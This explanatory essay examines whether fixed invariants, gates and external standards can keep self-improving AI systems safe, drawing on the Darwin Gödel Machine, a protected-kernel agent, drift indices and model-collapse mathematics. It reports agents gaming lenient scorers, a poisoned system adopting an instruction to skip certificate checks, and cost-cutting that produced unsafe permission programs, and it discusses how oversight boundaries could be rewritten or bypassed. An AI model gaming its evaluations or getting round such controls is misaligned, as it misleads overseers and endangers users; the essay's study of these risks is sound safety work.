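# What Fixed Invariants Can and Cannot Secure in Self-Improving AI Systems

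## Self-improvement loops, metrics and invariants

A self-improving AI system helps produce its own successor. It may rewrite the instructions it runs on, train on data it generated or edit its own code. The changed version then does the next round of work. The strong form is recursive self-improvement, which *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one still, and so on.

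The idea of self-improving machines goes back to the 1960s, when I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could edit the rules of thumb it used to solve problems, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its success depended heavily on the user, who judged its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, replaced the user's judgment with mathematical proof. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes the machine's software as containing axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment, plus a utility function that the user chooses. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase that utility.

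Both designs include a check on changes, which is a person's judgment in EURISKO and a proof in the Gödel machine. Such checks matter for safety because a system that can rewrite itself may also rewrite whatever made it acceptable. One proposal is therefore to fix something that the system cannot alter, either a rule that every change must obey or a measure of success.

### The loop

A self-improvement loop repeats four steps.

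1. There is a current version of the system, Aₜ.
2. The system, or a helper program, proposes a changed version, A′, often after reading a record of what went wrong before.
3. A gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects proposals, examines A′.
4. If the gate accepts, A′ becomes the next version, Aₜ₊₁. If it rejects, Aₜ₊₁ is simply Aₜ, and the loop starts again.

The gate relies on an evaluator, which is whatever produces the score or verdict, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained model or a person. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They call an evaluator a "verifier" if its approval carries a guarantee and a "judge" if it doesn't. They also sort loops by who or what validates the changes: a person reviews each one, an automatic signal decides while people audit the outcomes, or the system validates and applies its own changes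 with no human review. Nearly all the work they survey falls in the second category.

Ren and colleagues divide a modern AI agent into two parts that a loop may change: a foundation model, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned in training, and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Changes to the scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights, which last longer.

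A loop can also change how it improves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. In the simplest variant, the agent adds an instruction to its prompt to run the tests before submitting. In the second, it instead revises the rule that selects its training examples, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. In the third, it revises the procedure that produces such selection rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Only the third variant counts as recursive under the paper's definition. In all three, the task objective and the acceptance criteria are set from outside the system and stay fixed, so a system can change how it improves without changing the standard it has to meet. Some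 systems also revise their evaluators, and Chen and colleagues call loops with no fixed external anchor "open-ended".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop small enough to follow in detail. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces proof with experiment, because its builders consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views and overwrites files. The agent's score is the share of tasks it solves on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. On the main benchmark, SWE-bench, the agent has to fix issues in open-source Python projects, and hidden tests determine whether each fix works.

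The DGM keeps an archive of agents and picks a parent from it in each iteration. An agent with score s and c working children gets a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c),

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has four working children its weight falls to 0.1, which gives neglected lines a turn. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the parent failed, hidden test results included, and writes a proposal for a general improvement. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, and the result is a child. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200. The DGM discards children that can no longer edit code.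 All the others enter the archive with their scores, and the parent stays there too, so acceptance here means addition and not replacement.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improved agents could view files by line and replace single strings, where the original had to overwrite whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best. The model weights, the rules of the archive and the formula for choosing parents stayed the same throughout. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a successor system that keeps the same archive-based structure.

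The public logs contain little evidence that the DGM's scores rose because the agent understood its mistakes and corrected them. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, examined 145 modifications and found that 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, while chance alone would have given about 16. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In a variant without an archive, where each working child replaced its parent whatever its score, the best result in 80 iterations was 23.3 percent. The same paper simulates the DGM with edits that have no average effect, using the DGM's own rules for choosing parents and admitting children. The median best score was 51 percent, and the real system reached 50 percent. The simulation tests whether selection would be enough to produce the rise, and other mechanisms may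 have contributed. But if selection among nearly undirected edits can produce the whole rise, the outcome depends heavily on whatever does the selecting.

### Limits and rankings

An invariant is a property that must hold before and after every accepted change. It determines which versions of a system are permitted, but not which permitted version is better. A metric is a measured score used to rank all versions, and it doesn't rule any out on its own.

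The DGM has both an invariant and a metric. The invariant is that an agent can still edit a codebase. The first agent and every archived agent satisfy it, but only 51.3 percent of the children in the main SWE-bench run did. The metric is the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves. It affects which agents later become parents, but not whether a child that satisfies the invariant enters the archive. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two children that scored below their parents, so requiring every child to outscore its parent would have cut that lineage off.

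One test can do both jobs. The first ten benchmark tasks serve to establish whether a child still has basic editing ability, which is a yes-or-no matter, and the number of them it solves also feeds into its score. Any metric becomes an invariant once someone attaches a threshold, for instance by requiring every accepted version to solve at least 40 percent of the tasks. (The DGM does use a 40 percent mark on SWE-bench, but only to decide which agents deserve the longer evaluation.)

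Invariants can also be converted into metrics, which can do harm. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding self-improvement, builds constraint preservation into the improvement process with explicit penalties for violations. A penalty on its own allows a large enough gain to outweigh a violation. Suppose a loop deducts 5 points for each broken rule. A change that breaks one rule and gains 12 points still nets 7, so the loop keeps it. A gate that treats the rule as an invariant rejects the same change regardless of its score.

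The true objective is what the designers want, which they may be unable to measure fully. The metric is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that objective. Zhang and colleagues want agents that are good at programming and at improving themselves, and they state that they assume a higher benchmark score indicates both. They also warn that if benchmarks miss properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. A system can also raise its score in ways that do not serve the true objective. This is called metric gaming, and the DGM produced a case of it. Invariants can be imperfect proxies too, since passing ten tasks is only a stand-in for being able to edit code.

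### Four properties of a fixed standard

A standard can be fixed, objective, testable or right without being all four, though calling it "fixed" tends to suggest the other three.

A standard is fixed if nothing in the loop has write access to it, meaning the ability to alter it directly or through successors. A rule written into the system's own code does not meet this condition if the system can rewrite all of that code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally that in such a program, some sequence of changes can alter a safety rule stored in the source, as well as the code of the evaluator meant to protect it. Unconditional protection therefore needs a boundary outside the program. The DGM's rules for choosing parents are fixed because the agents edit only their own code, which does not include those rules.

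A standard is externally grounded if it depends on something the current version of the system does not produce, such as an experiment, a proof checker or the rules of a game. The rule "keep whichever version rates itself highest" is ungrounded even if the system cannot change it, because the ratings come from the system. Tests that run real programs are grounded, but they are not fixed if the agent can edit the folder they are in.

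A standard is checkable if a person or program can establish, with reasonable effort, whether a given version meets it. The Gödel machine requires a proof of improvement, but Zhang and colleagues dropped this strict requirement because nobody can produce such proofs for realistic systems. "Causes no harm over the next ten years" is uncheckable for a simpler reason, which is that the decision to accept or reject a version has to be made before the ten years have passed.

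A standard is valid if it tracks what people want. Survey papers often do not address this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification takes the objective as given and does not capture whether the criterion is still right.

A standard can have the first three properties and lack validity. For example, a benchmark might ask an agent to write programs that fetch data from a server, and pass each program if the data arrives. The agent cannot alter the tests, the server really responds or fails to, and a machine can check the result in seconds. But if some of the servers use self-signed security certificates, which a careful program would refuse, programs that skip the certificate check score higher, and the loop favours agents that write them. Pu and colleagues describe a similar case, an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno deliberately poisoned a benchmark with tasks of this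 kind for a self-improving system called Hyperagents. The part of the system that makes the improvements added a standing instruction to bypass certificate verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Locking the tests more firmly would only have kept the wrong standard in force for longer.

### How far AI-led research had gone by late 2026

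The laboratories' own figures from late 2026 show AI systems doing a growing share of AI research while people still direct it. According to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) relays the company's caution that part of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, the September model, but said some ideas for its November successor arose in conversation with the company's coding assistant. Anthropic's self-reported figure is the 26 percent in the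 title of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides a partial outside check. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. The same review found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. According to OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

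As people hand over more of these decisions, more depends on what stays fixed. Can a property survive while everything around it changes, and what has to enforce it? Does an external standard guide the changes or only limit them? How many good changes must an automatic gate reject to avoid ever accepting a bad one? What happens when a system finds a way to raise its score without doing the work, and can anyone then improve the metric without losing the fixed reference point it provided? Even if every chosen property persists, do those properties amount to alignment with human values? Corrigibility, a system's disposition to let authorised people correct, retrain or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them, might be the property to hold fixed, if anyone can define it precisely enough for a gate to check. If all of that worked, what would human overseers still need to do?

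## How a property can be kept fixed while the system changes

An invariant persists for the same reason a proof by induction works. Suppose the first version of a system, A₀, has some property P, and the gate accepts a change only if the changed version also has P. If the gate rejects a change, the old version, which already has P, stays in place. Every later version therefore has P, however many changes the loop makes.

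The argument works only if nothing rewrites the gate, the gate's test for P is accurate, and a version that had P last month still has it today. Any of these conditions can fail in a real loop.

### Rules inside a program that can rewrite itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, examine the case in which the gate is part of the program that changes. Their program contains a complete description of its own code. In each round, it reconstructs its source from that description and simulates itself for a limited number of steps. An evaluator then assesses the record of the simulation and passes a verdict to a modifier, which writes the successor. The evaluator and the modifier are both part of the program's source.

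The central theorem is that such a program can rewrite every region of its working code. The hard case is the core that does the rewriting, because a program is likely to break if it overwrites the instruction it is executing. The proof avoids this with three steps that keep every intermediate version working. The program copies a new core into a spare region as plain data, changes a pointer so that the next version starts from the new core, and then overwrites the old core, which no longer runs.

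A corollary of the theorem, "No internal hard invariants", is the basis for the earlier point that unconditional protection needs a boundary outside the program, such as a separate runtime, hardware or an institution. The boundary must be outside because some sequence of changes can rewrite both a safety rule and the evaluator that guards it. The corollary also covers the Gödel machine, which stores its axioms as rewritable text.

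The corollary is about what a program could reach, not what it will do. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every possible string until it reaches the target. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that a stricter evaluator restricts the paths a system takes, but maintain that it never restricts which programs are reachable in principle.

Even that seems too strong. Under their definitions, each program has exactly one successor, the one its stored evaluator and modifier produce. A program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged fits the definitions and never rewrites anything. The proof connects such a program to all the others by substituting a different evaluator and modifier, a change the program itself might never make. The proof therefore supports a narrower claim, that nothing in the layout of a self-rewriting program makes any region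 immune to change. A safety rule stored in such a program lasts because the program's own decisions leave it unchanged, and one bad decision could alter it.

### Whether a system would keep its goal by choice

Some theorists think we can rely on those decisions. An agent with a goal has a reason to keep it, because its future versions will do more for the goal if they share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, representing the agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things might go. They conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, one that always picks the action with the highest expected value.

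Whether an agent keeps its utility function depends largely on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future. Suppose a library robot's utility is the number of books it shelves, and it expects to shelve 100 tomorrow. It could rewrite its utility function to assign 1,000 to every outcome, but it would then have no reason to shelve anything. If the robot evaluates the rewrite with its current utility function, it compares 0 books with 100 and leaves the function unchanged. If it evaluates each option with the utility function it would have afterward, it compares 1,000 with 100 and makes the change.

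Designers could also build a robot that ignores self-modification when making predictions, and so plans as though its goal will always be to shelve books. This robot has no incentive either to rewrite its goal or to avoid rewriting it. If the action that triggers the rewrite saves a few seconds, the robot will take it. Goal preservation therefore requires an agent that predicts how a modification would change its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current goal.

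An agent like this can leave its utility function unchanged and still stop behaving as the function was meant to make it behave. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out the agent altering its percepts, the sensory inputs to the function. The library robot counts books through a camera, and it could hold a photograph of full shelves in front of the lens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model agents that can control their own inputs in this way. They compare agents that seek reward, goals, accurate predictions and knowledge, and find that a device for faking inputs undermines the utility function of all but the knowledge-seeking agent.

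Perfect rationality is also a strong assumption. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the harmlessness result fails once the agent's rationality has limits. Small errors could add up. If an agent misjudges one modification in a hundred, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 modifications is about 63 percent. After a misjudged modification, the modified agent judges the next one, possibly with a worse goal or a worse understanding of what its edits do. Current systems are far from perfectly rational in this respect. In the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits repaired the failures that had prompted them no more often than chance would predict.

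The rival answer identifies a real source of stability, but only under assumptions that no existing self-improving system is known to meet. An agent with a mistaken utility function also has the same reason to protect it as an agent with a good one, which makes it harder to see how a willingness to be corrected could persist in the same way.

### A kernel the agent cannot write to

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent with the kind of boundary the corollary requires. The agent works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding smaller circuits or better codes. It can change only its "genome", which consists of its prompts, tools, skills, notes on what has worked, and procedure for proposing improvements. A separate "kernel" contains the scorers, the archive, the budget limits and the gate. Ganesan puts anything that would let the agent change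 its own grade in the kernel. The agents work in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that contain no kernel files or hidden test data.

The gate first checks which files an edit changes. An edit may change only genome files, and no more than 12 of them, and it must leave every kernel file identical to the byte. The gate rejects any other edit before grading it. If the edit passes, the gate runs the edited version on two sets of tasks. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03, and the cost may not exceed 1.5 times that of the current version. If the gain exceeds 0.3, the gate flags the edit as an anomaly and holds it for a person to review.

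As far as Ganesan could tell, the boundary held. No agent appeared to try to read the hidden data or escape its sandbox, although Ganesan did not search the logs systematically for such attempts. But during six days of work on fourteen problems, only one self-generated change reached the gate, a set of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. It raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, and the gate rejected it. All the research results therefore came from the genome Ganesan started with, so they provide little evidence that the boundary would hold as the system changed.

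The scorers inside the kernel caused more problems. Agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration. One task asked for the smallest transformer, a type of neural network, that can add two ten-digit numbers, and the scorer counted the network's parameters. An agent rewrote four of the parameters as constants in the program code, which the scorer didn't count. Within two and a half minutes, it had a score for one parameter, although the network really had five. In a search for planets in telescope data, an agent noticed that the scorer set no limit on credit for one-off dips in a star's brightness, so it submitted 240 of them. A third exploit relied on a formula that gave an unconfirmed candidate more partial credit than a confirmed solution.

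Two of the verifiers, which Ganesan had written by hand, stayed exploitable for a full iteration. The kernel kept the scoring programs exactly as he had written them, including gaps that the agents could exploit without write access. Only someone who could edit the kernel could close the gaps, and the planet scorer alone went through four rewrites. The kernel was fixed for the agents but not for the operator, and the project would have produced false results if the operator had also been locked out.

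### When a version stops satisfying the rule

Induction can also fail when the gate is intact and its tests are accurate for the conditions they cover. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly edit small programs that control permissions, such as whether an agent may open a file, use a tool or act on a user's consent. Each sequence of edits began with a correct program. The models were told to make it more efficient or easier to read, while ensuring that it still completed all permitted work and took no unauthorised action. Because the tests covered permitted work too, a program could not pass by refusing everything. The language models themselves did not change.

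Looking up a permission on every request costs money. A program can save money by remembering the answer and looking it up again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. A program with this shortcut passed every initial test. After four generations, the researchers added a condition in which a permission could depend on a grant made elsewhere. Someone could now withdraw the grant without changing the token's version number, and the program with the shortcut would keep acting without permission.

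GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were unsafe in 22 of its 24 histories once the new condition arrived. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to miss permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct, as did the original program in every history. The pressure to cut costs had produced programs that relied on an unwritten assumption, and no test could reveal this until the assumption became false.

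The outcome then depended on how the system chose which program to run. In a further 48 histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used components from existing self-improvement software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. When the system kept ranking programs by their scores from before the change, it retained the same unsafe programs in 22 histories through 100 iterations, even though each affected archive already contained a correct program. In a matched comparison over 60 edits, refreshing the scores with current tests reduced the number of unsafe histories from 22 to 0. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, 3 of the 48 histories were still unsafe with refreshed scores, compared with 25 with the old scores.

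It also mattered which program the system rechecked. A self-improvement loop chooses a program to run and a program to edit next, and the two may differ. In the original 72 histories, rechecking only the program chosen for editing left 22 unsafe programs in use, as many as with no rechecking. Rechecking the program that ran removed all 22 on the main tests, even where the system kept editing an unsafe one.

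A second failure can occur without any change in the rules. If the current version is faulty, rejecting a change keeps the fault running, even though rejection is harmless in the inductive argument because the old version stays. The researchers took 42 programs that had already failed and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for repairs, two proposals at a time. Both proposals failed the tests in 6 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current program left all 14 cases unsafe, while returning to the original program made all 14 safe. In a related experiment with three other models, 14 of the 42 programs were still unsafe after six generations if the models kept editing the failed version, compared with one if they edited the original.

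Programs still improved under these safeguards. Systems that ran the full tests throughout, or that rolled back to an earlier version that passed the current tests, ended with fully correct programs that used on average more than 43 percent fewer resources to run. That figure excludes the resources used for testing, which could outweigh the savings for a program that runs only a few times.

The experiment is favourable to invariants because the starting programs were correct, the researchers could state the permission rules exactly, and the conclusions assume that the tests are right about the conditions they cover. A system meant to stay honest or considerate has no original version that anyone has shown to be correct, so it has nothing equally safe to fall back on. Expired test results are also likely to be a problem for properties other than permissions. Pu and colleagues warn that earlier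 verification may stop being valid when a system changes its own improvement procedure, and that such changes can also weaken auditing and rollback. A loop that is supposed to preserve a property therefore has to recheck the version in use whenever the relevant conditions change, and its designers have to decide in advance what to do if no version passes, such as pausing the system.

### Measuring distance from the starting point

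Permission rules have definite answers, but many of the properties people care about do not. *SAHOO* combines explicit constraints with a more general safeguard, a measure of how far a system has moved from where it began. Its Goal Drift Index compares the system's current output with its original output in four respects:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

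The semantic part measures the distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. The distributional part tracks how the spread of recent responses has shifted. Structural drift covers features such as length and the use of lists, and lexical drift covers vocabulary. The weights come from a small calibration set in which people labelled cases of drift. The loop stops if the index passes a threshold, which was 0.44 in the reported results.

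The test used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on 189 tasks, with up to 20 rounds of improvement for each.

| Task type (63 tasks each) | Quality, start to end | Mean drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The constraints held perfectly where a program could check them easily, as with valid Python syntax. They held least well for truthfulness, where 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications and 48 were overconfidence. After a violation, the improvement process listed the broken constraints in the next prompt for the model to fix. Violations stopped the loop only if a round preserved no constraints at all, so the truthfulness constraints worked as strong reminders rather than invariants.

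The results are weak evidence that the safeguards preserve anything under self-modification. The loop improves the model's answers by prompting it again with feedback, which is a much smaller change than new weights or new code. There was also no comparison run without the safeguards, so drift might have been low anyway. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable result, 27.5 percent and 91.5 percent, and only the second matches its count of 173 out of 189.

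The index can also miss a large change in meaning. Its semantic part can be at most 1, so on its own it contributes at most 0.38, which is below the threshold of 0.44. A response could move as far as possible in meaning and still pass if its format, vocabulary and overall distribution stayed close to the original. Those features would usually move as well, but a system that kept its style while changing its aims could go undetected. The index can also penalise improvement, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one counts as movement away from the start.

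*SAHOO* acknowledges a more basic limitation. The index measures divergence from a given baseline, so the detectors may not reveal misalignment that was already in the baseline. A system that starts with bad values and keeps them would show no drift.

### Who guards the guard

Another evaluator could check the baseline, but then something has to check that evaluator. The same regress can arise for every protected component, so a kernel that protects the scorer, for example, would need protection too.

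As far as tampering goes, the regress can stop at a component that nothing in the loop can alter, because that component needs no further guard against the loop. This may be hard to achieve, because write access includes indirect routes. Tětek and colleagues count influencing the operator and exploiting bugs among the ways an agent can modify itself, so the boundary has a gap if the agent can persuade an operator who can edit the kernel. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that human and institutional oversight is at present the only natural outside boundary. They want a human veto over self-modification, with the gate's machinery physically and administratively out of the system's reach. "Only" seems too strong, since the Infinity Machine's kernel is ordinary software that rejects edits without consulting a person, although a person wrote that kernel and can change it.

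The regress is harder to stop when the protected component itself may be wrong. Ganesan tried to address this in an autonomous mode, where an agent chooses an open problem and writes the scorer for it. The kernel tests the scorer on cases with known answers, and another agent looks for invalid solutions that the scorer would accept. After the search for a solution, an agent that has never seen the scorer checks the result independently. In the first of three runs, these checks caught a serious error. The task was to beat a record of 215 for the size of a certain error-correcting code, but the auditing agent found that public codes had already reached 223. Without the audit, the system would have rediscovered a known code and reported it as new.

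A later run looked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. It aimed to sort 31 inputs with fewer than 180 comparisons, the best known number. The agent that wrote the task entered the scoring scale backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The checks missed the mistake because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it gave better networks higher scores. The agent writing the final report noticed that two figures for the record disagreed but did not work out why.

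No agent found a network of 179, so the error did no damage. If one had, the system would have counted it as a step backwards and left it out of the report. The kernel would also have blocked any agent that tried to correct the reversed scale, because protecting part of a system guarantees that the part will persist. To find this mistake, someone had to know that fewer comparisons are better and check the scores against that.

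## How an external standard gives change a direction

The loop's own scores could not show that the scale in the sorting-network task was backwards. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue more generally that a system that learns only from its own output has no basis for preferring one change to another, so the direction has to come from a criterion the system does not produce. This is a stronger claim than that external grounding catches mistakes, and most of it rests on a few lines of mathematics.

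### Why imitation gives no direction

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts its weights so that the text in the training data becomes more probable. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is cross-entropy. For data from a distribution P and a model with distribution Q, it has two parts:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The first part, H(P), is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

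Now suppose the data come from the current model, Qₜ, with no filtering. The successor's loss is H(Qₜ) + D(Qₜ‖Q). The first term doesn't depend on the successor, Q, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when Q equals Qₜ. The successor with the lowest loss is therefore an exact copy of the current model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A successor that learns from these answers has a loss of 0.881 bits if it is also right 70 percent of the time, 0.922 bits if it is right 80 percent of the time, and 0.912 bits if it is right 60 percent of the time. Any departure from the predecessor raises the loss, and here the improvement raises it slightly more than the deterioration does.

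This derivation covers only pure imitation. A model could instead grade its own answers and learn only from those it rates highly, which would move its successor towards answers the grader rates highly. That is progress if the grader contains information that the generator does not use. Zenil and colleagues accept that any filter or reward changes the process and needs its own analysis. The evidence on self-grading is mostly discouraging. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and others that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying can make the answers worse. Rechecking an answer against explicit constraints seems to work better. Chen and colleagues also rank improvement signals, from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided self-assessment, and find that higher-ranked signals go with stronger demonstrated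 self-improvement.

### Model collapse

Real training uses a finite sample, so the copy is never exact. Over many generations the errors can accumulate into model collapse, in which models trained on their predecessors' output become repetitive and resemble the original data less. Rare outputs tend to disappear first. An answer with a probability of 1 percent has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 samples. If it is absent, a successor that matches the frequencies in the sample gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

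Zenil and colleagues calculate how fast diversity declines in a simple case. They define diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation draws N samples from the last one and reproduces their frequencies, expected diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/N per generation. With 100 samples, expected diversity halves after about 69 generations. If N stays fixed, a single output eventually has all the probability.

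Chance determines which output that is. On average, sampling doesn't raise or lower any output's probability, so the model in the earlier example has a 70 percent chance of ending up always right and a 30 percent chance of ending up always wrong. Its expected accuracy is still 70 percent. Larger samples slow the loss of diversity, and if they grow fast enough some diversity survives indefinitely, but they don't make the model any more likely to end up always right.

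### How outside data corrects an error

Suppose instead that each round mixes in some data from a fixed external distribution P. If a(t) is the external share in round t, and the model learns the mixture perfectly, then

Q(t+1) = a(t)P + (1 − a(t))Q(t).

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q(t+1) − P = (1 − a(t))(Q(t) − P).

Each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a(t), so the fraction of the initial error left after several updates is the product of these factors. If each update removes 10 percent of the remaining error, 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent, of the initial error is left after nine updates.

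The share can change over time. Zenil and colleagues consider shares that shrink towards zero, and the outcome depends on how fast they shrink. In the table, t starts at 0.

| Updates completed | Error left if a(t) = 1/(t+2) | Error left if a(t) = 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| Limit | 0 | 50% |

With the slower schedule, the shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, and the error tends to zero. The faster schedule's shares, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, add up to only about 0.64, and half the initial error remains permanently. In general, unless some round uses only external data, the error tends to zero exactly when the sum of the shares is infinite.

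The slower schedule corresponds to a pool that starts with one batch of the original model's output and gains one equal batch from P in every round. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool when it is added than the previous one did, but the original batch's share also keeps shrinking, so its errors have less and less effect.

This result overturns a claim that Zenil made in an earlier, single-author version of the same paper. Zenil called a positive external share "a permanent necessity" and argued that collapse follows whenever the share tends to zero. Zenil also assumed that a system must rely less and less on external signals as it becomes more autonomous. The proof treated a shrinking pull towards P as if it eventually became zero, and so overlooked its cumulative effect. In the current version, a share that stays above some positive floor is sufficient for correction in the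 mixture model but not necessary. The current version also no longer assumes that autonomy leads to collapse, since a highly autonomous system could keep running experiments.

With finite samples, each round adds new sampling noise while the external data remove old error. The paper's supplement proves that the error still tends to zero if the external shares sum to infinity and the number of external examples per round, N × a, grows without limit. Both conditions hold when the share is 1/(t+2) and the sample size is (t+2)². The external share then shrinks toward zero while the number of external examples grows. When the share has fallen to 1 percent, for example, each round uses 10,000 examples, about 100 of them from P.

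### Three kinds of loop

In the mixture model, grounding is a supply of data, but a standard can also be a test. Zenil and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop. In a closed loop, the system produces the candidates, the training targets and the evaluation. In an externally evaluated loop, the system may produce every candidate, but something independent judges them. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system also builds explicit explanations, such as programs, equations or causal models, and tests their predictions. For example, given 2, 4, 6 and 8, it might form the rule "successive even numbers", derive 10 and 12, and check whether they come next.

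A loop can train almost entirely on machine-made data and still be open, as long as it measures its results against an independent standard. A program that learns chess by playing against itself generates all its own games, but the rules determine who won and the program cannot change them. A theorem-proving system can write every proof it learns from while a sound checker decides which ones are valid, regardless of the system's confidence. A model that rewrites code to run faster can time the result. None of these checks requires a person to judge each result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, with its hidden tests, also belongs in this group, and Rong He's simulation of it suggests that an external score can give a loop direction even when the proposals have none.

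Zenil and colleagues compare a closed loop with two open ones in a small experiment. A hidden rule generates a sequence of zeros and ones. The system sees the first eight digits and then has 14 rounds to work out the rule. In the closed loop, it adds the digit predicted by its current best rule to its evidence. In one open loop, it receives the true digit at a random position. In the other, it asks for the true digit at the position where its leading candidate rules disagree most.

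The closed loop finished with 53.8 percent accuracy on 64 further digits, barely better than guessing, and identified one of the 48 hidden rules. With true digits from random positions, accuracy reached 99.0 percent and the system identified 42 rules. When the system chose its own questions, it identified all 48 and needed fewer rounds, about five on average instead of seven. All three loops remained consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so an internal consistency check could not have distinguished the failing loop from the successful ones.

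The size of the gap is unsurprising because the open loops received up to 14 more true digits than the closed one. The hidden rules also came from a known set of 11,250, and 14 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are just enough to identify one rule in a set that size. In language or science, the correct explanation may not be among the candidates.

In a companion experiment, a system improved without new evidence by doing more computation on the evidence it had. The observations stayed fixed at 16 digits while the system searched through longer and longer programs that might have produced them. At the largest search budget, averaging the predictions of all compatible rules gave 74.8 percent accuracy, compared with 54.4 percent for a small neural network trained on the same digits. The true digits still served as the standard, because they determined which rules remained compatible.

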